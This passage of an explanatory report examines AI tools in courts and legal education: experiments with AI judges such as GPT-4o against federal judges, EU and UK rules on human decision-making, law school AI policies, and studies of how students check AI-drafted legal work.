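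Some researchers would give the decision itself to a model. *JUSTICE* (2026), unrelated to the British charity of that name, describes an experimental system that retrieves the relevant law and past cases, then uses one LLM to form a provisional conclusion and another to write the judgment. The researchers based this process on how a judge works. If a court adopted the system, the judge, like the Association's arbitrator, would start from a conclusion the AI had already reached. Yoo (2025) reports in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* that Liu Guixiang, a judge of China's highest court, said in 2025 that final decisions must rest with humans.

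### A randomised trial with Pakistani judges

Better evidence on speed comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an assistant that uses RAG to draw on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third got only the general course.

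Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the typical level of exposure, the increase was 6.3%, or 1,848 cases per district a year. The increase in Shenzhen was 50%, but the tools and courts differ too much for a direct comparison. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the written judgments did not decline. Appeals are an imperfect measure of quality, because litigants who can't afford to appeal may accept a bad judgment.

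Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it four times as much as those who had only the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where hallucinations are more likely and answers take longer to check.

### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested how an AI would decide a case by itself. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges in a 2016 study, and later to law students. The appeal was based on the real trial of a Yugoslav army chief accused of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his support towards the crimes.

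Spamann and Klöhn had varied the defendant and the precedent, an earlier decision by the same court. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant, a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war. Others read about a Serb who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. Separately, some judges received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, while others received one that supported reversing it. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so the judges could depart from them. The defendant's character was not supposed to matter to the legal question.

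Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

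GPT-4o responded to the precedent but not significantly to the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. Posner and Saran conclude that the model was a competent but formalistic judge, meaning one who applies legal rules and ignores everything else.

However, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 38 of the 50 runs in which precedent supported reversal, so it leaned towards upholding the trial court's decision. The judges showed sympathy for the defendant only when precedent supported conviction, and the percentages imply that about ten judges read that version with the sympathetic defendant. When precedent favoured him, they were more likely to uphold his conviction, which neither precedent nor sympathy explains. Chance may have played a large part. The judges also had only an hour, and three of the 31 gave reasons that contradicted their decision, a mistake GPT-4o never made.

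No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons, which read like ordinary legal argument. This supports Liu and Li's concern that reasons can defend a decision without revealing what led to it.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they prompted it to consider sympathy, its answers mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them. When they prompted it to adopt five different judicial philosophies, including some that favour departing from rules, it upheld the conviction every time. Sympathy affected its answers only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, and the effect was in the wrong direction, since it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic.

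The researchers also repeated the experiment with six newer models, each at two randomness settings. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest, followed precedent regardless of sympathy. Llama 4 Scout also followed precedent, but sympathy had some effect on its decisions. GPT-4.1 was the only model whose decisions were closer to the judges' than to the students', but it followed precedent at one setting and tended to decide against precedent at the other.

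Posner and Saran report that the sympathetic details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. This weakens their suggestion that it may have missed those details because it could handle the longest documents only as summaries. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, and a single war crimes appeal is weak evidence of how any of these models would handle a debt or eviction case.

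### Fairer, or lacking mercy?

The model may have been fairer, because a man's remorse after a war does not change whether he aided crimes during it, and two people who did the same thing should get the same decision. The sympathetic defendant was also a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the apparent sympathy may partly reflect feelings about nationality. A poor litigant who comes across as angry or evasive could benefit from a decision-maker that disregards that impression.

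Posner and Saran are inclined to disagree. No legislature can foresee every case, and they consider it part of a judge's job to depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result. A single model also may not reproduce the differences in how judges think. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who calls it the better judge must accept that students are better judges than professionals. This argument is less decisive than they suggest, because students could be better at applying one precedent to a written file and still be worse at assessing a witness or running a trial.

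The experiment is also a poor test of mercy, because the question was whether the conviction was legally sound. Mercy is more clearly relevant where the law gives the judge a choice. Suppose a tenant fell behind on her rent while her son was in hospital, and the court may postpone her eviction. A judge can give her two months to pay, although the landlord is entitled to the flat now. An LLM could weigh the same facts and might recommend the same two months. But it could not take responsibility for making the landlord wait, and the tenant might reasonably want a person to have considered her situation. British survey respondents rated tribunals as less fair even when AI only summarised the file.

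The same discretion also allows bias, as seems to have happened when judges in Virginia departed from risk scores. A court that values discretion could ask judges to record why they depart from a rule or an AI draft, and could then check whether the departures benefit some groups more than others.

Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes that turn on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. Much would depend on who decides which disputes are low-stakes. A $3,000 judgment is minor to a debt buyer, but paying it can take a fifth of a defendant's wages for months.

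### Laws that require a human decision-maker

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The same goes for AI that does similar work in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures. Tools for purely administrative jobs, such as removing names from judgments, are exempt. The Act therefore permits AI drafts of judgments, but its preamble states that a human must still make the final decision.

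Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Courts that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, a design that allows a judge to override a draft will not ensure that she reads it critically. Ben Green has proposed a stricter rule, under which agencies would have to show that oversight works before they use a tool.

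Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when the person explicitly consents, a contract requires such a decision, or a law authorises one with safeguards. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

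Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a word that is difficult to apply when a person signs an AI draft. If any human signature took a decision outside the article, an official could approve hundreds of drafts a day unread. The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning might cover an AI draft that an official almost always signs, though a draft judgment is very different from a credit score. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement".

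American arbitration law has no such rule, and the statute that governs arbitration was written in 1925, long before AI could make awards. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that an award made by AI without human sign-off might not be enforceable.

Judges in England and Wales have guidance on AI rather than a statute. Under the October 2025 version, they are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name. The guidance accepts that AI can help with summaries and administrative work, but advises against using it for legal research or legal analysis, the part of a judgment that Shenzhen's model generates. Judges do not generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, including any use of AI. A litigant who suspects that a chatbot wrote the reasons for ruling against her may therefore have no way to find out, unless the judgment contains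 an obvious sign such as an invented case.

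## How law schools teach students to check AI

A judge who signs a draft written by AI, or a legal aid lawyer who approves a letter written by AI, must be able to spot its errors. Most practising lawyers finished law school before these tools existed, so they have had to learn this skill at work. Some American law schools now require students to study AI, although many also ban it by default in graded work.

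### How many schools require AI training

The newest count comes from an online archive of law schools' AI policies by Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School. On 2 August 2026, the archive listed 26 schools with mandatory AI instruction and 66 with optional courses, certificates or clinics, according to LawSites' *New Site from Suffolk Law Dean Andrew Perlman Catalogs AI Policies* (2026). The archive covers 128 of the 196 US law schools, so the 26 are about 20% of the schools in the archive and 13% of all US law schools.

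Both percentages are rough. Perlman used ChatGPT to find and summarise many of the policies and has not checked every entry by hand, and LawSites used Claude to analyse the data. The archive may have missed some schools' requirements. Anyone who wants more reliable figures can follow its links to each school's own document.

The requirements vary widely. In February 2025, Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland became the first school to make a weekend AI course compulsory for first-year students, according to the ABA Journal. Ohio State runs three workshops for first-years, while Texas has set AI learning goals for all three years of its degree. In an older American Bar Association survey, 55% of responding schools had classes dedicated to AI, but only 29 of the 200 deans surveyed replied.

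In an April 2026 survey of 1,874 US law students, only 30% of third-years thought their school was preparing them to use AI in practice, according to ABA Journal's *Students say law school isn't prepping them to use AI in practice* (2026). Almost half of all respondents said that AI rules varied by professor. Thomson Reuters, which ran the survey, sells legal AI and so benefits if schools seem to be falling behind. The survey also measured how prepared students felt, which may have little to do with how well they can find errors in AI output.

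### Unaided work first, or early use

In 2026, UC Berkeley's law school, which was behind the legal aid field trial, adopted one of the strictest rules on students' use of AI. Students may not use AI at any stage of graded work, from brainstorming a topic to correcting grammar, according to ABA Journal's *UC Berkeley Law School restricts use of AI by students*. They may use it to find sources but remain responsible for verifying them, according to LawSites' *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026). Professors can give written permission for other uses. Most of the 58 schools whose rules on graded work are in Perlman's archive also ban AI by default, so Berkeley is unusual mainly for how much its ban covers.

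The main argument for teaching legal skills without AI first is that students need those skills to check AI's work. A defence of this view in TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026) holds that someone who can't analyse cases and build an argument won't recognise a good argument from a language model. Joan Neal bans AI from her contract drafting course at the University of Chicago for the same reason. She told UChicago News' *Law School updates curriculum to prepare UChicago students for AI era* that her students are drafting contracts for the first time and can't yet tell whether an AI draft is good.

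In a strategy published on 9 July 2026, the University of Chicago Law School describes the first year as the time when students are worst at judging AI output (*AI Hub*, 2026). It will therefore ban laptops and phones from core first-year classes in 2026–27, with a few exceptions, and hold exams without internet access. In the research and writing course, however, students spend the year both writing without AI and using it to research, revise drafts and prepare for oral argument, and instructors review the writing and the AI use with them. Previously, the school kept AI out of that course in the autumn and allowed it in the winter.

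Older Chicago students will have to discuss their long research papers with a professor in person after submitting a full draft. A student who let AI do the reasoning may struggle to answer questions about the paper. Lawyers similarly have to answer questions when a judge asks about a case they have cited.

Supporters of early use argue that students will need AI in their first summer jobs and are already using it. Almost six in ten use it several times a week for academic work, and much of what they know about it is self-taught, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 Law Student Pulse Survey* (2026). A teacher of Case Western's required course argues in Bloomberg Government's *Law Schools Must Move Faster on Teaching AI in Legal Practice* that schools neglect a core duty if they don't train students to use tools that are already changing legal work. In a June 2026 memo, Texas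 dean Robert Chesney asked professors to stress the value of students doing the hard work themselves first, but also to make sure they learn AI skills, as Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026) reports.

The two sides mostly disagree about timing. But a year of writing without AI does not teach students to check it, since AI memos can contain errors that students rarely make themselves, such as quoting a case that does not exist. Even a school with a strict ban could teach checking without letting students generate any text with AI. Mark Lemley, a Stanford professor, includes AI-written answers in his intellectual property exam and asks students to grade them, according to Stanford University's *Inside Stanford Law School’s evolving AI curriculum*.

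Suffolk students learn through classroom exercises that AI can help with brainstorming and outlining but isn't yet reliable for final drafts or legal analysis, according to National Jurist's *AI enters the classroom as law schools prep students*. That advice will become outdated as models improve, but the habit of opening the sources should stay useful. Teachers at the University of British Columbia built a legal aid tool for students that asks questions instead of giving answers, and planned to test it in a legal clinic in 2026, according to UBC News' *Using AI to support law students and expand access to justice* (2026). Students still have to do the analysis, so there is less AI output to check.

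### Checking an AI memo on an eviction defence

Students can use a single memo to practise most of the checks that a lawyer's duty to verify requires. The facts, cases and statute in the following example are invented.

A landlord gave a tenant a three-day notice to pay $1,950 or leave, then sued to evict her. An AI-generated memo predicts that the tenant will win because the notice included $150 in late fees, and such a notice may demand only rent. The memo cites three cases, *Ortiz*, *Bell* and *Carver*.

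The student first checks that each case exists. She enters the reference for *Ortiz* in a free database and finds a tax case with a different name. She then searches for the name, finds nothing, and removes the citation. The rule it was cited for may still be right, so she makes a note to look for a real case that supports it.

She then reads what the other two cases held. The memo quotes *Bell* accurately, so software that only matches quotations would have passed the quotation. But the sentence comes from the judge's summary of the tenant's argument, which the court rejects two pages later.

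*Carver* did hold that a notice can't include late fees. The student checks whether it is still good law by looking for later decisions that cite it and reading the current statute. The legislature has since let landlords include late fees if the lease defines them as rent. The defence now depends on the lease, which the memo never mentions.

The student then has to go back to the client's file to look for missing facts. She needs the lease, and she needs to know how the landlord delivered the notice, whether he accepted any money afterwards, and whether the flat needs repairs, which might give the tenant another defence. The most urgent question is when the tenant received the court papers, because the tenant could lose by default if nobody files an answer in time.

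Next, the student searches for authority against the client, as the landlord's lawyer will. She finds *Dunn*, where a court upheld a notice that overstated the rent by a small amount. American lawyers generally have to tell the court about binding authority directly against their client if the other side hasn't, so missing *Dunn* could cause more trouble than losing an argument. If she had found nothing, she couldn't have been sure that no such case existed. Emily Kapur, a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, told Stanford University that negative assertions are sometimes the hardest to confirm.

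Finally, she records what she changed and why. For *Bell*, she might write that she removed it because the quotation is the tenant's argument, and cite the page where the court rejects it. A supervisor can check that entry without repeating the whole review, and a teacher can see which steps a student skipped. According to UChicago News, Mark Templeton, who runs an environmental law clinic at Chicago, already makes students disclose when they have used AI so that they can debate the quality of its output with him.

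By the end, the student has reduced the memo's confident prediction to a possible defence that depends on the lease. The checking has also taken far longer than the 15 minutes the Stanford team allowed for a lawyer to review an AI-drafted letter. Legal aid lawyers won't have that long for every draft, so students need to learn which checks to do first. Here, the date of the court papers matters more than any citation.

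### Stanford's AI for Legal Help class

Students in Stanford's AI for Legal Help class learn to check a whole tool, which may produce thousands of answers. Hagan and Al Haider (2026), in *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report*, describe how five student teams worked on problems that three legal aid groups had chosen:

- a housing phone line that couldn't keep up with calls
- letters asking a landlord to accommodate a tenant's disability
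- defects in eviction notices
- requests to reopen eviction cases that tenants had lost by default
- criminal records in Oklahoma that people may be able to clear.

The students came from law, computer science, data science and policy, and most had never built an AI tool. From January to March they interviewed staff, mapped how the work was done, and built a first version with Replit, which writes software from instructions in ordinary language. All five teams had a working website by the end of March, and they tested their sites from April to June.

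As part of scoping, teams decided where to use AI. Two teams built their core logic without a language model. One of them, the Oklahoma team, turned the state's rules into a decision tree and used AI only for one narrow classification step. The eviction notice team also began with fixed rules, but its software was only about 20% accurate. The team found it more promising to give a language model written instructions for each defect, covering the statute, when to flag the defect and when not to. The model also had to quote the words in the notice that it relied on, much as the Default Assistant in Los Angeles quotes the case file.

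### How the Stanford students judged quality

Each team assessed its tool against five "gates": accuracy, ease of use for its intended users, human oversight and safety, whether the organisation could adopt it, and whether staff could maintain it afterwards. The students had hoped the legal aid lawyers would give them a standard for a good answer, but the lawyers had never written one down. The teams spent hours going through examples with the lawyers to turn the lawyers' judgement into specific criteria.

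One team asked two experienced reviewers to label the same invented eviction notices, and the reviewers differed from each other about as much as either differed from the model. Some of the model's apparent errors were therefore points on which lawyers disagreed. The same problem affects any classroom exercise with an answer key, so a teacher should have a second lawyer check the key before grading students.

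The phone line team learned that an average score can hide a serious failure, since a high mark for a pleasant voice can offset a low one for turning away an eligible caller. The team made such errors an automatic fail. It also stopped the tool from rejecting anyone, so a person now reviews each caller who seems ineligible.

Some faults appeared only when the right person tested the tool. In the disability letter tool, a long conversation could exceed what the model could process at once. A tenant might ask at the start to keep an emotional support animal and then receive a polished letter that didn't mention the animal. The team changed the tool to store key facts as the tenant gave them and write the letter from that record. On the phone line, legal aid paralegals found faults that simulated callers and other students had missed: the Spanish version broke down, some cases went to the wrong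 place, and the tool rejected a caller too early.

The team working on reopening eviction cases set out to build a tool for tenants who were days from losing their homes, but concluded that these tenants could not check a sworn statement or recognise an invented citation. In tests, stressed users tended to trust polished output. The team redesigned the tool for trained staff, who would review everything before a tenant used it. It decided that a lack of other help can justify building a tool, but not releasing it unsupervised when its failures are predictable. This rule is reasonable for sworn statements, though it leaves tenants waiting for staff who are already scarce.

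Hagan and Al Haider also suggest that a tool with 70% accuracy and mandatory lawyer review might be safer than one with 95% accuracy and no review, but this depends on how good the review is. Out of 100 answers, the first tool would get 30 wrong and the second five, so the lawyer would have to correct at least 25 of the 30, without spoiling any correct answers, to match the second tool. In an earlier version of their report, they preferred a quick tool with 70% accuracy to a slower one with 90%, arguing that a fast human catches the errors. The later version is more cautious. The class did not measure how many errors a reviewer would catch, and judging by Caddy and the British asylum tools, organisations seem to measure this seldom.

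The report is the teachers' own account of five projects. It gives good evidence of what can go wrong when people build legal tools, but doesn't test whether the students became better at finding errors than classmates who took another course.

### A trial of two AI tools with 127 students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reports the first randomised trial of how AI affects law students' work. Students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work rose only slightly and unevenly. Where GPT-4 did improve quality, the weakest students gained most.

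Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools, Vincent AI and OpenAI's o1-preview. Vincent AI is a legal product that uses RAG. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but it had no legal database. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan completed six legal assignments, using no AI for some, Vincent AI for others and o1-preview for the rest.

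| Result in the 2025 working paper | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in quality, on four of the six tasks | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Fall in time taken, on five of the six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Instances of invented material | 3 | 11 |

Neither tool improved the quality of work on the one transactional task, a non-disclosure agreement. The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks, a narrower range than in the working paper. Two law firms helped pay for the trial, and the tools' makers provided free access but no money.

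The invented material is the most relevant result for checking, because it was in work that students had handed in. If the researchers split the assignments evenly between the three conditions, each had about 254, and students let through roughly one invention for every 23 assignments with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent AI. The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students with Vincent AI produced about as much invented material as students with no AI. Access to real legal sources seems to have reduced the problem, but the numbers are small and the tools date from 2024.

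Most of the gains were in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the analysis on three tasks, but the evidence that either tool made students' work more accurate was mixed. Supervisors may therefore find neat writing a less reliable sign of careful work when a junior lawyer has used AI.

### Whether AI weakens students' own skills

Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota later tested whether students learn less if AI does the first part of the work. About 100 second- and third-year students took part in autumn 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four tasks.

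The students first had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and write a memo explaining the rule. A randomly chosen group used Gemini and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. Next, they had an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem, again without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

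Students who used AI on their first memo did better when they later applied the rule without it, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. Their first memos were also 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Schwarcz explained on the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage on the later task disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the first memo. He concluded that AI had helped students understand the law and that they retained this understanding.

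Students could consult their first memo while they applied the rule, so those who had used AI may have done better because their notes were better, even if they understood no more than the others. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test because students answered them without notes, and early AI use did not reduce comprehension there either. But with only six questions, the researchers could have missed a small loss.

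The students also used AI carefully. The researchers told them to upload the sources, ask follow-up questions and check the answer against the originals. All of them had completed at least a year of law school, so the trial doesn't contradict Chicago's reason for restricting first-years. Schwarcz remains cautious about first-year students and says the effect of years of AI use on lawyers' skills is still unknown.

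The final revision comes closer to testing how well students check AI output. Weak memos tended to improve with Gemini, but strong ones often got worse. Schwarcz thinks that tired students with little time accepted changes that made their wording vaguer or repetitive. If so, they missed errors in documents they had written themselves an hour before, which suggests that tired lawyers may also miss errors when reviewing someone else's file.

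But part of this pattern could have appeared without AI. Some memos get a high mark partly through luck, such as a generous grader, and are likely to score lower when someone marks a new version. Likewise, some memos get a low mark partly through bad luck and are likely to score higher the next time. Everyone used Gemini for the revision, so there is no comparison group to show how strong memos would have scored if students had revised them alone.

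### Distrust is not the same as checking

A course full of stories about AI inventing cases may leave students more suspicious of AI, and a school could mistake that suspicion for skill. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, showed that suspicion depends little on the text. They asked 75 Czech lawyers and law students to rate legal documents for correctness and language, and varied whether the label named a human or AI as the writer. Participants clearly preferred the documents they believed a human had written, although the ones labelled as AI-written were no worse.

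Lawyers may prefer AI answers when they don't know who wrote them. Salinas et al. (2026) asked law professors to compare pairs of answers blind. On average, the professors preferred answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to those from human instructors in about 76% of comparisons, and answers from NotebookLM in about 75%. These preferences don't establish that an answer was correct for a particular client. New Jersey's public defender office, for example, judged NotebookLM too unreliable.

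A lawyer could therefore mark down an accurate memo because AI wrote it, and approve a flawed one because it reads well and isn't labeled as AI-written, without checking the sources in either. Distrusting all AI output can also harm people. The law students who reviewed debt cases without AI rejected many valid claims, and a legal aid lawyer who rejects every AI suggestion may discard the argument that would have kept a tenant in her home.

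A fair test of checking would mix planted errors with correct statements and count both missed errors and false alarms. If an AI memo makes 20 claims and five are wrong, a student who challenges all 20 finds every error but also raises 15 false alarms. A student who challenges five and is right about four misses one error and raises one false alarm, but would be far more useful to a busy supervisor.

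Schools are well placed to run such a test because they teach first-year writing in separate sections. A school could randomly choose half its sections for the eviction exercise and give the rest an ordinary research class. Months later, every student would get a new memo containing errors, as part of an assignment that doesn't mention checking. The teachers would record who opened the cases as well as who found the errors. They would need to use a current model, since its mistakes are likely to be rarer and harder to spot than the ones students practised on.
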